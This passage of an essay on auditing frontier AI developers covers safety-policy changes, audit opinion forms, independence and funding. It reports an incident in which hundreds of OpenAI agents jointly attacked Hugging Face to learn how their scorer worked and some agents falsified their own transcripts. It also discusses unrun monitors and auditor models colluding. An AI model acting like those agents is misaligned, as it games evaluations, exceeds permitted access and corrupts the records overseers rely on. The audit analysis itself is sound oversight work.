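People disagree about whether Anthropic was right to make the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a leading developer of the new policy, concedes that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible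 for this impression. An auditor can quote what the company promised and show when the wording changed, but can't settle the dispute.

Two policies can also apply at the same time. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework stayed in force. Not For Private Gain considers the new document weaker. For example, it largely covers models deployed outside the company, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers internal deployment. If an auditor reported only that OpenAI "followed its safety framework", readers couldn't tell whether the finding covered internal research models.

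### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how difficult it can be to establish what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

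They agreed with the company on seven questions, covering the models and instructions involved, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first the investigators had far less. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much was missing, the investigators drew messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. A sample that small is compatible with coverage of anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent, but OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages and estimated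 coverage at roughly 30 percent.

OpenAI then provided a much larger set, and another check suggested that the investigators had just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, it would have been based on less than a third of the activity related to the attack. Auditors can test whether other records are complete in the same way, by drawing items from one record and looking for them in another.

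Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and their mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

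GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might not have let it read the transcripts. Without any AI help, the investigators could not have covered the material in six days.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that proves a successful break-in, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the flags the agents already had would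 have worked.

Some agents also learned to falsify their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had altered a command or its output, so the transcript no longer showed what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they admit they might have missed better forgeries. An auditor who relies on logs therefore has to ask whether the model could have changed them.

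OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators say that, apart from what they noted in the report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that some decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

The agreed scope is a more serious limit for a governance audit. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI supplied the account of the June alert and the decision to resume testing, and the investigators didn't verify it. Their work provides good evidence of how the agents behaved, but much less evidence of how well the company managed them.

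### What a pre-release test would have missed

A pre-release test would probably not have covered the main model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. Testing one agent at a time would also have missed the cooperation among agents. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

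The attack arose from a combination of impossible tasks, a shared service and a very large number of agents running at once. Testers can now simulate these conditions, and it would be worth doing, but few would have known to include them all before the incident. Even a perfect simulation of the agents would not have shown that the on-call staff would let the test continue.

### Options for an internal audit function

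An internal audit function can examine the company all year round and report directly to its board, whereas outside investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices for a company that wants such a function.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
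| Scope | Models, the systems around them, governance, or all three | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest |
| Sourcing | In-house, outsourced, or an internal head with outside specialists | Insiders create less security risk; outsiders are more independent |
| Frequency | Yearly, every three or six months, after particular events, or continuously | Frequent audits stay current but take up more of the safety teams' time |
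| Access | Policies and charts; procedures and reports; interviews and incident records; logs, code and test results | Deeper access gives better evidence but creates more security risk |

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then give each person only the access they need. They also recommend auditing different subjects at different intervals. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of models would on average come after three releases.

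They expect governance audits to stay valid longest, because oversight structures don't change often. This may be true of committees and reporting lines, but Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. The rules may therefore need checking more often than the structures.

Internal auditors could have questioned the decision to resume tests on 7 July, before the attack, if they had known about the June alert and had the authority to ask. Their independence would still depend on the board, because reporting to directors protects auditors only if the directors are willing to disagree with management. That may be difficult for a board that shares almost all its members with the company it oversees.

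### Outside compliance reviews

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to fill this gap. They suggest thorough periodic reviews of subjects that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

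Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, and since version 3.2 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review. The review is narrower than a compliance review, because a reviewer who sees only the report can't tell whether staff followed the procedures it describes.

METR has proposed fuller investigations after incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would look for the cause of the misbehaviour in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. The July investigation did some of the work METR proposes, but did not cover the causes in training or the remedies.

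### The objection about paperwork

Critics may object that governance audits reward companies for good paperwork, much as management-system certificates can. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". OpenAI's response in June illustrates the danger. A tool raised the alarm, responders investigated and identified the source, and the on-call staff gave advice. An auditor who only counted how many alarms staff had investigated could have given the company full marks two weeks before the attack.

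Auditors can, however, test controls in operation by triggering an alert, trying to release a dummy model, or putting a tester in the sandbox. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on the tests that led to the July attack. Reading a policy that promised to monitor agents would not have revealed that gap, but planting a harmless violation could have. The objection is therefore strong against audits that only check for a rule and a signature, but much weaker against audits that include such tests.

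Drills are less useful for testing judgement. The responders in June knew what the agents were doing, but misjudged how dangerous it was. An auditor could show experienced responders from elsewhere the evidence the original team had on 27 June and ask whether they would have stopped the test. To reduce hindsight bias, the auditor should mix this case with alerts that turned out to be harmless and withhold all the outcomes. If nearly everyone would have stopped the June test but let the harmless cases continue, the original decision was probably poor. If they split evenly, the company may need a clearer rule more than better staff.

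## Combining the findings in one report

An auditor who has tested the model and examined the company still has to work out what the findings mean together. A single overall score would hide how the findings depend on each other, and choosing how to weight them would also be a problem.

How much a behaviour matters depends on what the model can do. If the flaw-finding model probes servers but can't break into one even with good tools, the probing is mostly a nuisance. If it can break in, probing in even one run out of 500 might be the most important finding in the audit.

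A model's behaviour affects how far readers can trust its capability score. A model that sandbags may be more capable than its score suggests, and one that copies answers may be less capable. Behaviour can also make the evidence about governance unreliable. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered their own transcripts. An auditor who finds such behaviour needs records that the model can't edit.

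Governance findings show whether the safeguards that were tested are the ones in use. Even a filter that stops every attack in the test can't protect a product that doesn't use it.

### An invented audit of model X

The company, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented. The company claims that the public cannot get serious help with cyberattacks from model X.

The auditor first defines the terms. "The public" is anyone who can open an account without proving who they are, either with the company or on another firm's product built on the model. "Serious help" is a working exploit for software in real use, or control of a simulated company network. The criterion is the company's safety policy, under which no public route may provide such help.

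**Capability.** Testers receive a version without refusals or filters, and it takes control of 14 of 20 simulated networks. The transcripts show that on two of those networks it used a password file the testers had left behind by mistake, so the auditor counts 12. If the model was sandbagging, the true figure is higher. Model X can clearly give serious help, so the claim depends on its refusals and the filters. If it had failed on all 20 networks despite a serious effort, a weak filter would have mattered much less.

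**Behaviour.** With its refusals restored but the filters off, the model refuses 88 percent of requests for an exploit, so the filters have to block the other 12 percent.

**Safeguards.** The testers then open ordinary accounts, which use configuration A with all filters on. None of their 600 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, the auditor could rule out a success rate above about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

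**Governance.** At this point the claim looks well supported, but the deployment log also lists a configuration B with a weaker output filter. The company created it after security firms complained that the normal filter blocked legitimate work. Forty business customers use it, and they account for 9 percent of all requests. Thirty-seven of the customers use it only for their own staff, but three have built apps that anyone with an email address can use. The employees who wrote the safety claim didn't know this. The auditor finds out three days before the work ends, too late to test configuration B.

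Even a nine percent exception matters, because attackers can choose which configuration they use. Anyone who discovers that one of the three apps is easier to trick will use that app every time. A claim about what the public cannot obtain therefore depends more on the weakest public route than on the average.

The auditor can't call the claim true, because nobody has tested configuration B. Calling it false would also go too far, because the model's own refusals and the weaker filter might be enough. The conclusion therefore reads:

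> "Between 2 and 20 November 2026, skilled testers with ordinary accounts made 600 attempts to obtain serious help with cyberattacks from model X in configuration A. None succeeded. Three public apps use configuration B, which has a weaker filter. We did not test configuration B, so we express no opinion on whether the public can obtain such help from model X."

The auditor can be more confident that the company did not have enough evidence for its claim, because it had never tested one of the configurations that the public could access. This would still be true even if configuration B later turned out to be safe.

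### Four forms of opinion

Financial auditors have standard forms for such conclusions. Under *AS 3101*, from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, an auditor can give an unqualified opinion when the accounts as a whole are fair "in all material respects". IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish regulator's version of the international rules, sets out the alternatives. The choice depends on whether the auditor found a material error or lacked evidence, and on whether the effect is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts.

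| Opinion | In a financial audit | What would lead to it for model X |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Every public route uses configuration A, or B withstands the same attacks |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a material problem, or a gap in the evidence, that isn't pervasive | One small app used B for two weeks, and the company closed it before anyone could test it |
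| Adverse | Material errors are pervasive, so the accounts are not fair | Testers easily obtain working exploits through a public app that uses B |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and the possible effects are pervasive | Public apps still use B, and the auditor couldn't test it |

The hypothetical audit ends in a disclaimer of opinion. A financial auditor might treat uncertainty about 9 percent of a company's assets as a limited exception, but one open route could make the whole security claim false.

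PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires a qualified opinion to include the word "except" or "exception" and rejects "subject to" as not forceful enough. The exception must also describe the possible effects of a gap in the evidence, not just the gap. An auditor of model X should therefore write "except for any working exploits that users of the app may have obtained", rather than "except that we did not test the app", which leaves readers to work out what might have gone wrong.

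Under IAASA's standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. This rule is sensible for AI audits too, since a company would be tempted to quote only the clean part. But customers who use configuration A have good reason to want its test results, so the conclusion above presents those results as facts and uses the word "opinion" only for the company's full claim.

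The company could also ask for a narrower audit from the start. The PCAOB lets an auditor report on a balance sheet alone, provided nobody restricts the auditor's access to the information behind it. Similarly, an auditor could give an unqualified opinion on configuration A if the company claimed only that A was safe. The report's title and the company's advertising would then have to name configuration A, because "model X passed its audit" would mislead people who use the three apps.

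An auditor may also have to disclaim an opinion because a criterion is missing. METR, for example, would probably have had to disclaim a formal opinion on gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't disclose its threshold for High capability.

### "Not examined" is a separate result

Suppose an audit plan lists 12 subjects, and the auditor examines eight and finds a problem in one. Reporting "one problem in 12 subjects" would count the four unexamined subjects as passes. A company could then improve its result by refusing access to the subject where it expects to do worst.

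EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* explains how its public database of test results avoids this mistake. It treats an empty field as "a claim not made", displays it beside the completed ones, and never estimates a missing score. An audit report could follow the same principle with four possible entries for each subject:

- examined, no problem found, with a note of how hard the auditor looked
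- examined, problem found
- examined, result unclear
- not examined, with the reason

The reason matters because running out of time is different from being refused access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite financial auditing standards as precedents, but those standards are more restrained. Under IAASA's rules, the auditor first asks management to remove the restriction, then tells the people who oversee management and looks for other evidence. If the auditor still can't get enough evidence and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where possible, or otherwise disclaims an opinion. PCAOB likewise says that a significant restriction imposed by the client should ordinarily lead to a disclaimer, not an adverse opinion.

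The restrained approach seems better for the auditor's own opinion, since a refusal doesn't prove that a filter fails. The report should still state the refusal prominently. A bank that reads it may reasonably decide not to buy the model.

### The contents of the report

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form for the background that readers need to interpret an audit. They based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviews with ten experts. It has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

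The researchers then checked 20 published reports on frontier models against the form.

| What readers need to know | Possible entry for model X | Existing reports that covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Nobody tested configuration B | 18 of 20 |
| Assumptions | The testers' accounts received the same filters as other customers' | 12 of 20 |
| The auditors' expertise | Five of the eight testers break into systems professionally | 12 of 20 |
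| Access, computing resources and time | Unfiltered model and deployment logs; seven weeks | 7 of 20 |
| Peer review or quality checks | Another firm rescored 50 attempts | 4 of 20 |
| Selection, contracts and conflicts of interest | The company chose and paid the auditor; one tester used to work there | 3 of 20 |
| When the findings expire | After six months, or after any of the listed changes | 0 of 20 |

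Of the 20 reports, 13 were developers' own papers and model cards, which wouldn't be expected to describe an auditor's contract. The seven by outside evaluators did no better on this point, all scoring zero for information about selection, payment and contracts. The sample ends in early 2025, and some later reports disclose more, such as METR's account of its agreement with OpenAI over gpt-oss. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

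Staufer and colleagues concede that fuller reporting takes time, which small organisations may not have. This is a fair reason not to document every methodological choice, but auditors should still report who paid, what access they had and when the work took place, because they already know all of this.

Brundage and colleagues add the level of assurance, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and recommendations for fixing problems. They also want the report to include the company's responses where appropriate, so readers can see what the company disputed and how the auditor answered.

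Individual test scores need their own documentation. EvalEval Coalition's Evaluation Cards place each score in a hierarchy of up to five levels, from a family of tests down to the exact scoring rule. Readers could then trace the figure of 12 networks out of 20 to the version of the network test used and the rule for what counts as taking over a network. They could also see that the auditor had excluded two successes, and why.

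Few published scores come with this much detail. When the EvalEval Coalition analysed about 102,000 results in June 2026, 96.5 percent of the separate combinations of model, test and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. For 180 model-test pairs reported by both a developer and an outsider, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, and the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of them on average. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the coalition's software didn't capture. The coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* puts the share with something missing at 78 percent, but it covers a larger collection and a different list of settings, so the lower figure isn't clear evidence that reporting has improved.

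Independent confirmation is also rare. For 98.2 percent of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the coalition's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences may be noise, because the threshold does not account for chance. Still, an audit report should list the company's scores and the auditor's own in separate columns, because averaging them would hide a disagreement that readers might want to investigate.

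### Public and confidential versions

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary for the public, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. It would be safer for the auditor to write the summary, because a company can mislead readers through emphasis even if every sentence is true.

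| Public version | Confidential version only |
|---|---|
| The claim, the opinion and the main reasons | Full transcripts and staff interviews |
| The configuration, test dates and results, with margins of error | Filter settings and the private test tasks |
| Everything the auditor didn't examine, and why | Internal documents about those subjects |
| Serious unfixed problems, in general terms | Instructions for reproducing an attack |
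| Who chose and paid the auditor, and the company's right to redact | Names of staff and customers |
| When the findings expire | Planned changes to the product |

A redaction must not change the conclusion a careful reader would draw. If the auditor has to remove a passage that supports an unfavourable finding, they should replace it with a general description and say in the report that the company asked for the change. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration when the two sides can't agree on a redaction.

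Naming the three apps that use configuration B would show attackers which apps have the weaker filter, but withholding the names would leave the apps' customers unaware of it. The auditor could tell the three firms immediately and give the company 14 days to move the apps to configuration A before publishing the names. Until then, the public version would say that three unnamed public apps use the weaker filter.

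Most readers won't read far past the first page. The experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level. The Evaluation Cards present the same records in a plain-language view and a technical view. The plain-language view replaces a list of missing settings with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." An audit summary should be just as direct about what is missing, because its readers are the least likely to look for gaps themselves.

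### When the findings expire

Each audit finding should lapse when an important assumption behind it stops being true, like the live certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose. The finding about configuration A, for example, assumes that the weights and filters stay the same and that ordinary accounts still use them. If the company loosens the filter, that finding lapses, but the network results remain valid because they came from the unfiltered model.

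The auditor of model X could set these rules in the report:

| Event | What the auditor has to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | Capability and behaviour tests, and attacks on the safeguards |
| A changed filter | Attacks on every configuration that uses it |
| A new tool, such as internet access | Capability and behaviour tests with the tool, and attacks on the safeguards |
| A new public route to the model | A check of its configuration, and attacks if that configuration is untested |
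| A new release policy | The governance review |
| A newly published method of attack | Attacks using that method |
| New weights and new safeguards together | The full audit |
| Six months since the last full audit | The full audit |

The six-month limit is a judgement, not a scientific result. Some limit is necessary because the company may not report a change, and because attackers get better tools even if model X stays the same.

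Incidents need a different procedure. Suppose a customer obtains a working exploit through configuration A in December. The auditor should suspend the finding at once and look for the cause. If the company loosened the filter after the audit, the finding was right in November and has lapsed. But if the testers' accounts had a stricter filter than other customers' accounts, the finding was wrong from the start, and the auditor has to withdraw it.

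Financial auditors make a similar distinction. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* include one standard on "Subsequent Events" and another on the later discovery of facts that already existed at the date of the report. An auditor who withdraws a finding should publish the reason where the report used to be and contact anyone known to rely on it. If the auditor only deletes the file, people reading old copies may not know that the finding was withdrawn.

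The obvious objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous, much deeper auditing costs several million dollars a year. If the company released a new version every month and paid for a complete basic audit of each one, it would spend $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year, which would be poor value compared with continuous auditing. A seven-week audit would also describe a version that the company had already replaced.

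Partial audits are far more practical. If a partial audit costs a tenth as much as a full one, two full audits and ten partial ones would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million a year, a quarter as much as twelve full audits. The saving would be smaller if most releases had new weights, because the auditor would have to repeat most of the tests.

Partial audits can also miss gradual change. Suppose each of ten updates raises the model's score on a 200-task cyber test by one point. No single rise would be distinguishable from chance, but the total rise of ten points probably would be. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the last fully audited one, not just with its predecessor. Several small changes may also interact in ways that no partial audit covers. IAASA allows for a similar problem in auditing accounts, where, in extremely rare cases, an auditor may have enough evidence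 about each of several uncertainties but still have to disclaim an opinion because of their possible combined effect.

Strict expiry rules could make a model less safe, because a company might postpone an urgent repair until after an important sale if every filter change cancelled the audit. The rules for model X could let the company install a stronger filter immediately, tell the auditor the same day, and keep the finding in force for two weeks, marked "under review", while testers repeat the attacks. If the company loosens a filter, the finding should lapse immediately.

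## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

In the hypothetical audit of model X, the company chose and paid the auditor, and one of the testers used to work there. The findings could still be right, but outsiders can't check the confidential evidence, so they need to know what the auditor stood to lose by reporting a serious problem.

### How auditors lose their independence

The best-known risk arises when the company being audited pays the auditor, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's contract to a more lenient firm. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors ended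 up with risky mortgage debt labelled as top quality.

A company can mislead readers by choosing among auditors, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a serious problem and three auditors each have an independent 20 percent chance of missing it. A company that hires one auditor has a 20 percent chance of getting a clean report. If it hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The private variants on Chatbot Arena raised scores in the same way. Companies should therefore have to disclose every auditor they hired, so that readers can ask about missing reports.

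An auditor who takes no money from a company may still depend on it for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies share their private models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. A company can put pressure on evaluators without threatening them, because it can invite a different one next time.

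Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. Excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts, and former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell their shares quickly.

People who move between AI companies and auditors bring useful knowledge. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A former employee knows which records to ask for but may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues. An auditor hoping for a job at the company may be reluctant to criticise anyone there. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.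 Where a long wait would exclude too many people, recent employees could do narrow technical work led by someone else.

A company that controls what auditors publish can undo all these precautions. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier don't. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, can also publish without permission, but Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the request. A clean report from the lowest tier is weaker evidence than one from the other tiers, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a critical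 one.

Auditors find it harder to stay financially independent in a small market. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. If a single firm audited all nine companies in the AI Safety Index for equal fees, each would provide 11 percent of its income. If three firms divided the work equally, each client would provide a third of its auditor's income. Competition between specialist auditors therefore makes each auditor more dependent on each client, unless it has other income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier auditing may need a higher limit.

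### Enron and the auditor of auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so rejecting the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Andersen staff also destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 the firm gave up auditing public companies.

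The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of US public companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. Companies still hire their own auditors and pay them separately, but the auditors now have to consider that an inspector may review the audit.

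Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, fine them or withdraw their accreditation, and sometimes have another auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The government would have final approval of its standards. Kalkar and colleagues would have such a body inspect some audits chosen at random, along with high-stakes audits and audits that had drawn credible complaints. The random inspections are important because a lenient audit that pleases the company may never draw a complaint.

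An overseer of AI auditors would start with fewer agreed standards than the PCAOB did, and would have to recruit inspectors from the same small group of specialists as the auditors. Oversight also doesn't remove the underlying incentive. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing suffered from "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis, when the PCAOB had existed for several years.

### Five ways to pay

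| Who pays | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee | Financial audits | Quick to arrange, and needs no new law | The auditor may fear losing the client |
| A levy or pooled fund | Drug companies' fees for safety reviews by the US regulator | The company pays but doesn't choose the reviewer | Needs a law and an administrator that companies can't influence |
| Government | The UK AI Security Institute, with about £66 million a year | No commercial client to please | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
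| Insurers | Mostly a proposal for frontier AI | An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | Insurers care mainly about losses they would have to cover |
| Philanthropy | METR | No commercial client to please | Donors may leave, and their interests can shape the subjects studied |

Kalkar and colleagues favour a compulsory pooled fund. One body would decide which auditors are qualified, while a separately governed administrator would collect fees, assign an auditor to each company and pay for the work. The fund would reserve some money for repeating audits and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original auditors could veto its use. The lead researchers belong to organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation and might benefit from such a fund, but this doesn't affect the argument for having companies fund audits without choosing their auditors.

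A voluntary fund is less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board can't continue for long unless Meta adds more.

The cost should be manageable. If nine developers each had two audits a year at $1 million per audit, the lower end of the estimate for AAL-2, the total would be $18 million. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. For audits required by law, a levy looks most promising because it prevents companies from shopping for an auditor. The law would also have to give auditors access, which a levy does not provide.

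### METR's money

METR received about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in 2024. Donors can spread a commitment over several years, so these figures are not necessarily annual budgets. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative, which is more than the $13.6 million given for all of 2024.

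METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. Its policy seems to have become stricter. In an undated post, its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

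METR accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, as it did during the Hugging Face investigation. This is less worrying than a fee, since METR can't spend it on salaries, but if a company withdrew the free use, METR would have to replace it or do less work. A levy could pay for computing as well as staff.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic also requires its evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or receiving funding from it. Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture as an example of an evaluation that a company commissions and pays for. "Funding" may therefore exclude fees for the evaluation itself, which are what critics of auditee-paid audits worry about.

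### Grading independence

Auditors traditionally treat independence as something they either have or lack. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading it from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents, including audits by other agents.

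| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | Nothing; it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tampering by the agent, but not by the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Tampering by anyone after the record is committed |
| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Fabrication before that point too, for example through cryptographic attestation |

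The grade for shared components depends on which of these the auditor and auditee have in common: model family, training data, tools, filters and hosting. An auditor built on the same model as the auditee gets grade 0. A person who independently repeats an important check counts as grade 3 for that check.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. This prevents an auditor from offsetting worthless evidence with excellent funding arrangements. But it also gives an audit graded 3, 0 and 3 the same overall grade as one graded 0, 0 and 0, although the company could improve the first by replacing a single tool. Reports should therefore give all three grades.

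METR and Redwood took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but their access depended on OpenAI's permission, so they would probably fall short of grade 3 for control. The scheme also brings out two problems that a reader who asked only about money would have missed. METR and Redwood relied partly on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI kept the transcripts, and agents had altered some of them, so the records weren't secure even against tampering by the agents.

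Grade 3 evidence may still be incomplete, because even a perfectly signed log may cover only part of what happened, as the first batch of transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators did. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to state what it covers, what it leaves out, and whether the recording finished. A high grade also doesn't improve the audit's questions or tests.

### Auditing a model with tools built on the same model

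Auditors increasingly need AI to read millions of lines of records. If the auditor's model belongs to the same family as the audited one, both may miss the same fault or be tricked in the same way. For example, a hidden instruction that hijacks an agent may also hijack the model checking its work. The two models might even cooperate to hide something.

Suppose the auditee and the auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The probability that both miss it is

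p² + ρp(1 − p).

If *p* is 20 percent and the misses are independent, both miss the fault 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 12 percent. With a correlation of 1, it is 20 percent, so the auditor adds nothing.

More auditors of the same kind help surprisingly little. If every pair has correlation ρ, *n* auditors are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

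Using different model families reduces the problem but may not remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44 by the formula above. They also cite an older experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance, since some problems are hard for everyone.

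They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would report only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle see. The calculation assumes that 90 percent of the faults missed by an auditor from the same model family are missed because of something it shares with the auditee, and that the internal team reports what it finds 60 percent of the time. The result needs caution because neither number was measured in real audits.

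An auditor can estimate how correlated the two models' errors are by planting known faults and counting how often both models miss the same ones. If a rival's model isn't allowed to read the company's records, people should check a random sample of them, including records that the AI tool marked as harmless.

### Laws and voluntary promises

American lawmakers often call auditors independent verification organisations, or IVOs. An IVO is a licensed or officially designated expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the American IVO laws and bills as of October 2026. The table adds New York's RAISE Act, the EU's code of practice and the White House Accord.

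| Rule | Who must be examined | By whom | From when | On what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody; the scheme is voluntary | IVOs designated by the state's Government Operations Agency | Designation by 2028 | Mainly the safety and risks of models | Official status for the IVO; no duty for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; the rule applies to AI auditors | – | Auditors register by 2029 | Not specified | A state registry of auditors |
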